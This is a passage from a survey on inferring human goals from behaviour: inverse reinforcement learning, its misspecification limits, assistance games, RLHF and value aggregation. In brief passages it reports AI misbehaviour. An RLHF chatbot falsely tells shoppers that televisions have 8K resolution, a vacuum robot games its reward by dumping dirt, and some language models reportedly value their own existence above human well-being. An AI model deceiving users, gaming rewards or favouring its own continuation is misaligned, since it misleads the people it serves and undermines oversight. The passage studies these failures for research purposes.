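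Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is considerably longer than the third and fourth, because it has to state how large each bias is in each situation. For example, people will pay more for something after thinking of an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Someone's policy includes what she would pay, but not how much of the price is a mistake. This part of the argument is a conjecture and may be wrong. If Maria's brain represents goals and then plans for them, the shortest program for her behaviour may contain her goals. Even so, the explanation with both signs reversed would be about as short.

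An assistant that predicts Maria's choices perfectly could still do harm if it is wrong about her goals. If it thinks she wants Ben to fail, for example, it might start hiding his tomatoes. Physicists face a similar ambiguity and still manage to separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions, although other ways of dividing them would give the same predictions. But a strange division does no harm in physics if the predictions are right.

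### Assumptions and other evidence

People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. One might be that people's choices usually serve their goals better than random choices would. This rules out the second explanation of Maria's behavior, and it seems safe for a cook in a kitchen. But to judge how much of the price of a box of chocolates is a mistake, the observer needs more detailed assumptions about human psychology, which are more likely to be wrong.

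What people say is also evidence of their goals. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 0.9 probability that Maria would say she wants to help if she does, and a 0.3 probability if she doesn't. If she says it, he should triple the odds that she wants to help. But these probabilities are assumptions too. Someone who always acted against her goals might also say the opposite of what she wanted, so her words and actions would both fit the wrong goal. What people say about themselves can also change. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the order of questions can affect what people say they value. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

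An observer might also look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player has a hand that only one possible hand could beat, but her opponent has been playing very confidently. She calls, so the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. If the observer could read her reasoning, he could see whether she calls when she thinks she will probably win or when she thinks she will probably lose. With a human player, he would first have to find out which brain activity represents her estimate of her chances. It would be easier to watch what she does when she knows her opponent's cards, although the observer would still have to assume that she acts on what she knows.

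### Biases that reveal more

An observer who knows exactly how an agent errs can use its mistakes to infer how strongly it prefers one option to another. An agent that never errs and prefers apples to pears will always take the apple, whether it prefers it by 0.1 or by 10. A softmax chooser with η = 1 takes the apple 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how eight biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and overestimating one's control over events, affect an observer's ability to infer an agent's rewards. They simulated agents with each bias in 20 random decision problems and gave the observer the correct model of the bias. For seven of the eight biases, at least one strength of the bias let the observer infer the rewards better than from a perfectly rational agent. This shows that biases can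 help inference, but because they compared each bias at its most informative strength, it doesn't establish that the biases people actually have are helpful.

They also simulated drivers changing lanes. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much she cared about speed. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead usually did the same, but if they cared enough about speed, they went off the road to overtake. The observer considered four possible reward functions, and typically gave the true one a probability of 0.50 when the driver planned three steps ahead, 0.44 for five steps and 0.25 for seven. He would have given it 0.25 before seeing her drive, so he learned almost nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead.

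The benefit depends on the observer having the right model. When Chan and colleagues interpreted biased agents' behaviour with a standard softmax model, the results were often worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. For example, suppose a short-sighted walker always goes to a small nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. The observer starts by considering two hypotheses equally likely, that the nearby reward is worth 1 more to her than the distant one and that it is worth 1 less. If he assumes softmax choices with η = 1 and full foresight, then after three walks he assigns a probability of only 0.05 to the true hypothesis, that the nearby reward is worth less.

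An observer can often avoid the worst errors with a rough model of the agent. In many of the tests, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed softmax choices. This was true even when the observer confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limit on the number of steps planned. However, all the agents were simulated and each had only one bias, while a real person is likely to have several at once.

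### Which errors standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the behavioural model are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. An error is harmless by their lenient standard if the inferred rewards always have the same best policies as the true rewards, and by their strict standard if both always rank all policies in the same order.

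| The observer assumes | Harmless by the lenient standard | Harmless by the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | No errors | No errors |
| Softmax choices, with optimal actions afterwards | Any error about how often the agent takes each action, if it takes the best ones most often and never rules any out | A wrong η |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some errors, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on the entropy bonus |

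Suppose an agent has three options worth 10, 1 and 0 and takes them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. These aren't softmax choices, but an observer who thinks they are (with η = 1) still identifies the best option. He infers that it is worth 1.1 more than each of the others, which he thinks are equally good. His error is harmless by the lenient standard, but his inferred rewards favour taking the first option 5% of the time and the third otherwise over always taking the second. The true value of that mixture is 0.5, while the second option is worth 1.

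None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, even by the lenient standard. Skalse and Abate thought that if these were nearly right, the inferred rewards would probably be nearly right too, but their next paper showed that the inferred rewards can still be badly wrong.

### Small errors with large effects

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in the opposite order. Two unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, he can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward function he infers and the agent's true one. The only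 condition on the environment is that the agent's actions have some effect on what happens next. The result covers almost any model with a constant discount factor, including the three in the table. They leave open whether something similar holds for hyperbolic discounting.

The reason is potential shaping, which moves reward between one period and the next without changing the agent's choices. Suppose a man can take a training course, which is worth −1 to him, and get a job one period later, which is worth 2. Skipping the course is worth 0. His discount factor is 0.9, so the course has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, and with η = 1 he takes it 69% of the time. The observer can work out the 0.8 from this frequency, but he thinks the discount factor is 0.91. Many pairs of rewards then fit, including these:

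| Inferred reward for the course | Inferred reward for the job | Value with a discount factor of 0.91 | Value with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.02 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| −8.3 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| −90.2 | 100 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

If the observer had used the correct discount factor, every pair of rewards that fitted would have given the course a value of 0.8, so it wouldn't have mattered which pair he chose. With a factor of 0.91, the error is 0.01 times the inferred reward for the job. An assistant that used the last pair of rewards and the man's true discount factor would advise him to skip the course.

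A slight error about the agent's surroundings can do the same. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent walks on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. Suppose a straight step to the right is worth −1 to the agent and each diagonal step is worth 2. Trying to go right is then worth 1 on average, so the agent often tries it. An observer who doesn't know that the grid is slippery infers that a straight step to the right is worth 1. An assistant that relied on this inference would send the agent right on firm ground, where every such step is worth −1. If the agent slipped only 1% of the time, the observer could make the same mistake only if each slip were worth 199.

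Both examples need extreme rewards when the observer's error is small. If he could rule out rewards above 10 for the job, the value of the course would be wrong by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case and that restricting the possible reward functions may help, as long as the true one is still allowed. The theorems therefore show that an observer can't assume a small error will have a small effect, but not how large the effect usually is.

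They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can be serious for any model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with the rewards. Someone who prefers apples to pears by 0.01 takes an apple 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference does so 49.75% of the time. A tiny error in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The mistake would do her little harm in a single choice of fruit, but it would matter more if an observer relied on the inferred ranking to make thousands of choices for her.

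### Agents that are still learning

Most behavioural models also assume that the agent's policy stays the same. But someone using a new film service may try several genres before she finds out that she likes thrillers. If the observer knows that she is learning, her early choices can be especially informative. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give an example with two actions, each of which is equally likely to produce an apple or a banana. An agent who knows this has no reason to prefer one action, so her choices don't reveal which fruit she likes. A learner who doesn't know it is more likely to repeat an action that has just given her an apple if she likes apples. If she estimates an action's worth from its last result and untried actions at 0, she will repeat it with probability 0.73 if an apple is worth 1 to her and 0.27 if it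 is worth −1.

An observer who ignores the fact that an agent is still learning can waste most of the data. Giles and Chan simulated a learner in a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, so a guess had a 4% chance of being right. After 181 walks, an observer who assumed a fixed policy did barely better than guessing. Another observer knew that the agent was learning but assumed the wrong value for one setting of its learning method. When the agent's true setting was in the middle of the range, this observer still gave the true rewards a probability of at least 20% for most of the values he might have assumed. The observer who ignored learning did worst with the earliest walks, which is a good reason to let people practise before recording what they do.

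In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can guarantee as the record of a learner's actions gets longer. The learner sees the rewards of its actions, but the observer sees only the actions. The paper considers two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner's average loss from not always choosing the best action falls towards zero. A softmax learner chooses according to its current reward estimates, which become accurate over time.

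| What the observer tries to infer | No-regret learner | Softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| What to do to get nearly the best result | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How often a softmax chooser with the true rewards would take each action | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| How much each action is worth | Impossible in general | Guaranteed, under conditions |

The guarantee for no-regret learners is simple to prove when the learner chooses repeatedly among the same options. Each time, the observer predicts that the learner's previous action is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner loses a total of 20 over 1,000 choices, acting on the observer's predictions loses at most 21. The observer doesn't need to know why the learner prefers one action to another.

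The observer can't do much better, because a no-regret learner may never reveal how much it values the alternatives. Someone who watches a thriller every night from the beginning may love thrillers and hate everything else, or she may like all genres equally. She has no regret in either case, so the observer will never find out which is true.

A softmax learner sometimes takes options it likes less, and the observer can use how often it takes each option to estimate how strong its preferences are. Suppose a woman watches thrillers and comedies equally often for 100 evenings, then learns that she values thrillers 1 unit more than comedies and watches them 73% of the time. An observer who uses her overall frequencies will infer a difference of 0.89 after 1,000 evenings in total, and 0.99 after 10,000. Her early exploration affects the estimate less as she makes more choices.

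The observer has to know η for this, and he can infer only differences between rewards. The guarantee also gets weaker when the learner rarely takes some action. In repeated choices among the same options, accurate estimates of every reward would also give him the other two things in the table, so the conjectures are mainly about finding better bounds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the softmax model doesn't capture people's limited ability to work out what their options are worth. They add that knowing only the best action might not be very useful, because an assistant may need rewards that still lead to good behaviour in a different environment.

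### The smoker

An observer who can predict what someone will do in any situation no longer has to worry about short records or missing data, but he may still not know what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecified models in IRL, give the example of a long-term smoker who would keep smoking in nearly any circumstances, even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may value smoking, or he may not value it but smoke because he is addicted, and both explanations could fit everything the observer knows. He may also be in denial about the risks, or believe that he would start again whatever he did.

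Steinhardt and Evans think that even perfect prediction of the smoker's choices would not show what he values. They argue that an assistant that respected his values should not offer him cigarettes at random moments, even though he would accept them. They don't regard this as imposing someone else's values on him, because he could keep smoking without valuing it. People judge such cases from their experience of addiction, which is hard to write down as a formal assumption about how someone chooses.

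On the opposing view, a smoker's choices are his preferences. If he says he doesn't want to smoke and then lights a cigarette, he is wrong about what he prefers. The idea of a "true" self that doesn't want to smoke may only be a way to disown a preference he dislikes. An advantage of this view is that observers can't dismiss whatever they disapprove of as an addiction. It is also close to the economists' view that a preference is only a pattern in choices.

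But the smoker's choices may not form a single pattern. He might smoke every day but ask a friend to hide his cigarettes, or decide to quit whenever he has a quiet week to think. Steinhardt and Evans mention the proposal that people's choices after enough reflection are the best guide to their values. A perfect predictor would know what the smoker would choose tonight and what he would choose after a week of reflection. The observer would still need a normative assumption to say that the choice made after reflection counts for more, or that the two count equally. So Steinhardt and Evans are right that prediction isn't enough. The opposing view is still a useful warning, because the observer may choose the assumption that gives the answer he wanted.

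## Learning human values for AI systems

An AI assistant that does the smoker's shopping has to decide whether to buy cigarettes, so its designers can't leave open what he values. They could write down his goals by hand, but people often state goals badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Value learning aims to avoid such mistakes by having the system infer what people want.

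### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). According to LessWrong, an online forum, he wanted to infer the rewards of people and animals, which nobody can see directly. He also thought that a machine might learn a task better from a demonstration if it first worked out the demonstrator's reward. He later became the best-known advocate of using IRL to teach human values to AI systems, including future ones much more powerful than any person.

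One attraction of learning human values from behaviour is that records of it are plentiful. Steinhardt and Evans mention Facebook logs, YouTube videos and history books, but most of this material doesn't come as the list of states and actions that inverse reinforcement learning needs. Given a video of two pilots, an algorithm would first have to recognise their actions, which may be as slight as a nod. If a pilot hit an attacker by reflex, it would also have to determine whether the blow reveals anything about his values. Computer logs are tidier, but they leave out people who rarely use computers. An algorithm that ignores forgetting might also infer from them that someone who keeps resetting her password means to do so.

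### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot should have one fixed goal, to get a person what she wants, and should learn what that is. A robot that instead adopted her reward function as its own would, on learning that she values coffee, try to get coffee for itself. They also object that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes people act as if nobody were learning from them. But if she wants the robot to make the coffee tomorrow, she should show it where the spare coffee is, even though this delays today's cup.

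They therefore describe the situation as a game between a person and a machine, now usually called an assistance game. Both players act in the same environment and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the machine's action, and θ is what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with only a probability for each possible θ. Nobody has to program the machine to learn or tell the person to teach, because both do better if the machine learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, to act optimally, the machine needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ.

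In their main example, a woman makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes many more. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, her options are:

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
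| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. Making one of each instead loses her 0.02 but gains her 4.1 from what the robot makes. She should make one of each whenever θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, whereas someone working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. An observer who didn't know she was teaching the robot would conclude that she valued the two equally.

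Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that used maximum entropy IRL to learn where to go on a grid. Across 500 reward functions, it did better after demonstrations chosen to teach it than after demonstrations that earned the most reward. It did best when it assumed a moderately reliable demonstrator. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour, and if it assumed near-perfect behaviour, many reward functions predicted the same path.

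Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) identify a class of games in which one well-chosen human action reveals the goal, which makes the rest easy to compute. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let a person and an assistant each learn a near-optimal policy.

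In the largest test so far, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plans. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. The assistant predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, then searches ahead for useful moves. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant learned to break the others. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

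The assistant needed a behavioural model of the players. Laidlaw and colleagues scored each model by how improbable real players' actions were under it, so lower scores are better. A model close to the softmax rule did badly, scoring 12.2, while a model that copied recorded players scored 1.9. The copying model built too slowly, so they added planning. The combined model matched the players' speed and scored 2.0. The recordings came from only five people, so the model may fit other players less well.

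*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the deeper objection that an assistance game allows for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the utility parameter θ never changes and the discount factor is constant, so the game can't represent a woman who wants to exercise but stops wanting to when she reaches the gym. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to most of the alternatives. Uncertainty about θ at least gives a machine a reason to let a person correct it.

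### When to ask

An assistant can also ask what someone wants, although questions take up the person's time. Suppose an assistant in Ben's kitchen thinks there is a 70% chance that he wants to make soup and a 30% chance that he wants to make cake. The right ingredients are worth 10 to Ben, the wrong ones are worth nothing, and having to answer a question reduces that value by 1. Fetching the soup ingredients straight away is worth 7 on average and asking first is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. If it were 95% sure about the soup, fetching the ingredients straight away would be worth 9.5, so it shouldn't ask. It also shouldn't ask when it is 70% sure if Ben loses only 2 by correcting a mistake, because fetching them straight away is then worth 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4.

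Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that makes this comparison with a language model as the observer. The language model lists several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action.

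In a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, depending on the version. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when they were set to a higher reasoning effort, so more reasoning alone didn't solve the problem. However, language models played the users, and real people may give vaguer answers or lose patience.

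*SpeakRL* (2025) reports that training a model with rewards for good clarifying questions raised its success rate in a set of task-oriented dialogues from 26% to 46%.

Language models can infer goals from actions as well as words. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) used them to write reward functions as code and revise them until they explained an expert's behaviour. The tests included simulated robots and phone apps. People can read the code, which makes a wrong inference easier to spot. But the experts were carrying out well-defined tasks, and their behaviour is easier to explain than a choice that could serve several goals, such as a student's decision to stay in on a Friday.

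### Reward models and written principles

Most developers of language models use a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score, called its reward, that predicts their choices. The usual formula is the softmax rule, so if raters prefer the first answer 73% of the time, its reward is 1 higher than the second's. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) points out that RLHF and IRL both learn from human input, with RLHF using comparisons and IRL using demonstrations. A reward model is therefore also an inference about goals, and the inference goes wrong if raters don't choose as the formula assumes.

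Developers can also write down a list of principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges answers against such a list. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that these judgements then train a reward model, much as human comparisons do in RLHF.

#### Effects that come later

A rater who judges an answer immediately has to guess what will happen if someone follows it. Liang and colleagues argue that RLHF therefore rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. In one of their examples, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. None of the three available televisions has it, but a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claims that two of them do.

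They trained a second chatbot on ratings that raters gave after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the required feature. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot can't influence them by what it tells the customer. They then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something without the required feature, and up to 1 for buying something with it, depending on the price.

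| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Shoppers' rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the difference. The shoppers cared a lot about what happened later but had false beliefs about what they were buying, so an observer might wrongly infer from the ratings that they didn't care. The study is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide harm, but weaker evidence about how much harm RLHF does in practice, because a language model supplied the training feedback and the chatbots were small. The shoppers also learned the outcome within the same session, so the study didn't test effects that take months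 to appear.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, studied longer delays in everyday life. For two weeks, a browser extension prompted eight people to rate their conversations with chatbots, and prompted them again after an event that suggested they had acted on the advice, such as an email confirming a booking. They gave second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. Their trust in the answers changed (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, which they attributed to checking other sources or reconsidering their options.

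This is weak evidence, because the study was very small and the participants rated six qualities. If there were no real changes and the six ratings were independent, at least one would show a result this strong about a quarter of the time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also don't say whether the earlier or later rating is the person's true preference. The later one seems the better guide here, because the participants had learned something between the two.

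In an assistance game, the machine gains nothing by fooling the person it is helping, because its reward depends on what she actually gets. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models this way. The assistant would talk to a simulated user, and another model would compare the result of the whole conversation with a task description that the assistant couldn't see. They haven't compared this approach directly with RLHF, which in Minecraft would have required raters to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. Written principles can require a model to consider long-term effects, but the model judging the answers still has to predict them.

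#### Priorities that conflict

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) notes that most research on aligning language models maximises a single reward. Using a single reward hides conflicts between people as well as within them. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The reward model will score short answers 0.41 higher, exactly as it would if every rater slightly preferred short answers. A language model that maximised this reward would give everyone short answers.

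Principles can express a strict ranking or a limit directly, for example that no benefit to the user justifies helping to build a weapon. But if a reward model is trained on judgements based on those principles, the limit becomes a penalty that a large enough gain on something else could outweigh.

#### Concern for others

A person rating an AI system's answers may mark down one that helps a user cheat his landlord, either because she cares about the landlord or because she wants to look responsible to her employer. A reward model trained on her ratings learns only the combined effect of such motives, as does an observer watching a player divide money in a dictator game. Written principles can explicitly protect the landlord, even if most raters would overlook him.

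In an assistance game with a single person, the assistant adopts her attitude to others. If her altruism weight towards strangers is 0.1, an assistant that maximises her utility will impose a loss of 9 on a stranger to give her a gain of 1. If she is spiteful, it will help her harm others.

### Whose altruism should a system copy?

A system that serves many people has to combine their interests. Rosenfeld and Xu write that welfare economists commonly average people's utilities, using weights chosen by a social planner. They stress that equal weights are also a value judgement. When RLHF pools comparisons from many people, the weights depend partly on how many comparisons each person supplies, and few people would defend that as a principle.

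Even with equal weights, some people count for more if the utilities already include concern for others. Suppose the kitchen assistant has a spare hour, which would be worth 3 to Ben or 4 to Leo. Maria has an altruism weight of 0.5 towards her friend Ben and 0 towards Leo, and neither man cares about anyone else:

| Who gets the hour | Sum of own rewards | Sum including Maria's altruism |
|---|---|---|
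| Ben | 3 | 4.5 |
| Leo | 4 | 4 |

If the assistant includes Maria's altruism, it helps Ben, although Leo would benefit more, because Ben's gain counts once for him and half as much again for his friend Maria. If Maria disliked Leo and gave him a weight of −0.5, the total for helping him would fall to 2. The effect grows when concern is mutual. If Maria and Ben each give a weight of 0.5 to the other's whole utility, including the other's altruism, a benefit of 3 to Ben adds 4 to his utility and 2 to hers, so it counts as 6.

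The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that counting people's preferences about what others get is a form of double counting. The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude malicious preferences such as sadism and envy. A designer could try to follow Dworkin by using only each person's own reward, the quantity Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred for their simulated chefs.

With real people, the separation is less clear. The person who felt only guilt and the one who felt both altruism and envy made identical choices between payoffs. If we remove their concern for others, the first has a weight of 1 on her own payoff and the second has 0.58, so the first would count 1.7 times as much in the sum. Their choices also don't show how to compare one person's units of utility with the other's.

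Leaving out altruism can also undercount the altruist's welfare. If Maria is happier when Ben does well, that happiness is part of her welfare and should arguably count, but if she merely thinks he ought to do well, counting her opinion gives him extra weight. She might pass him the same tomatoes in either case, so we can't infer her motive from that choice alone.

For a system that serves the public, people's own rewards seem the better starting point, because how much help Leo gets shouldn't depend on how many friends he has. But Maria can reasonably expect her personal assistant to help her do Ben a favour, and copying her altruism towards him is part of doing that well. Copying her indifference to Leo is harder to defend if it leads the assistant to harm him, so the assistant also needs limits that don't come from her preferences.

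### Inferring a language model's own goals

Researchers have also begun to treat language models as the agents whose goals they want to infer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question several times and in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent. They then fitted this rule:

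P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The variation in utility plays the same role as Rust's private shocks, but follows a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel one. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the probability of choosing the better one should be 84%.

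Larger models gave more consistent answers. The largest models' preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They also report that some models valued their own existence above human well-being. When they trained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in new scenarios. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the same method to 144 scenarios about education, with ten questions for each of the 10,296 pairs.

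The models do choose consistently, but that doesn't show that they have goals. Sen pointed out that a utility function can fit any person who chooses consistently, whatever their motive. A model could also be consistent if it answered as it expected a typical person or a fictional AI to answer. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, and a model gives up nothing by choosing "A" or "B". Better evidence would come from tasks in which the model had to give something up, for instance by scoring lower on its assigned task to bring about the outcome it said it preferred. Researchers would still need to rule out that the model had misunderstood the task.

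In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to try to recover the training reward, which they already knew, from the models' outputs. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or harmless with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85%. New models trained on these rewards did as well as or better than the originals on toxicity tests.

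However, Joselowitz and colleagues gave the method a large advantage by pairing harmless outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the untrained one, which sorted the text by the property they hoped to find. An auditor who didn't know what a model's developers had rewarded wouldn't know to sort it this way. The reward recovered from the larger model also classified text slightly better than the true reward did, so it can't have been the same function. In a simpler test with single adjectives, the recovered reward identified 90% of the cases it was meant to detect, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40, so it was much better at separating good from bad than at judging how good or bad something was.

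Even a perfect match would reveal only what the developers had rewarded, which can differ from the goal the agent learned. The agent that collected useless keys had been rewarded in training for opening chests, so an auditor who recovered that reward exactly would have expected it to leave the surplus keys alone.
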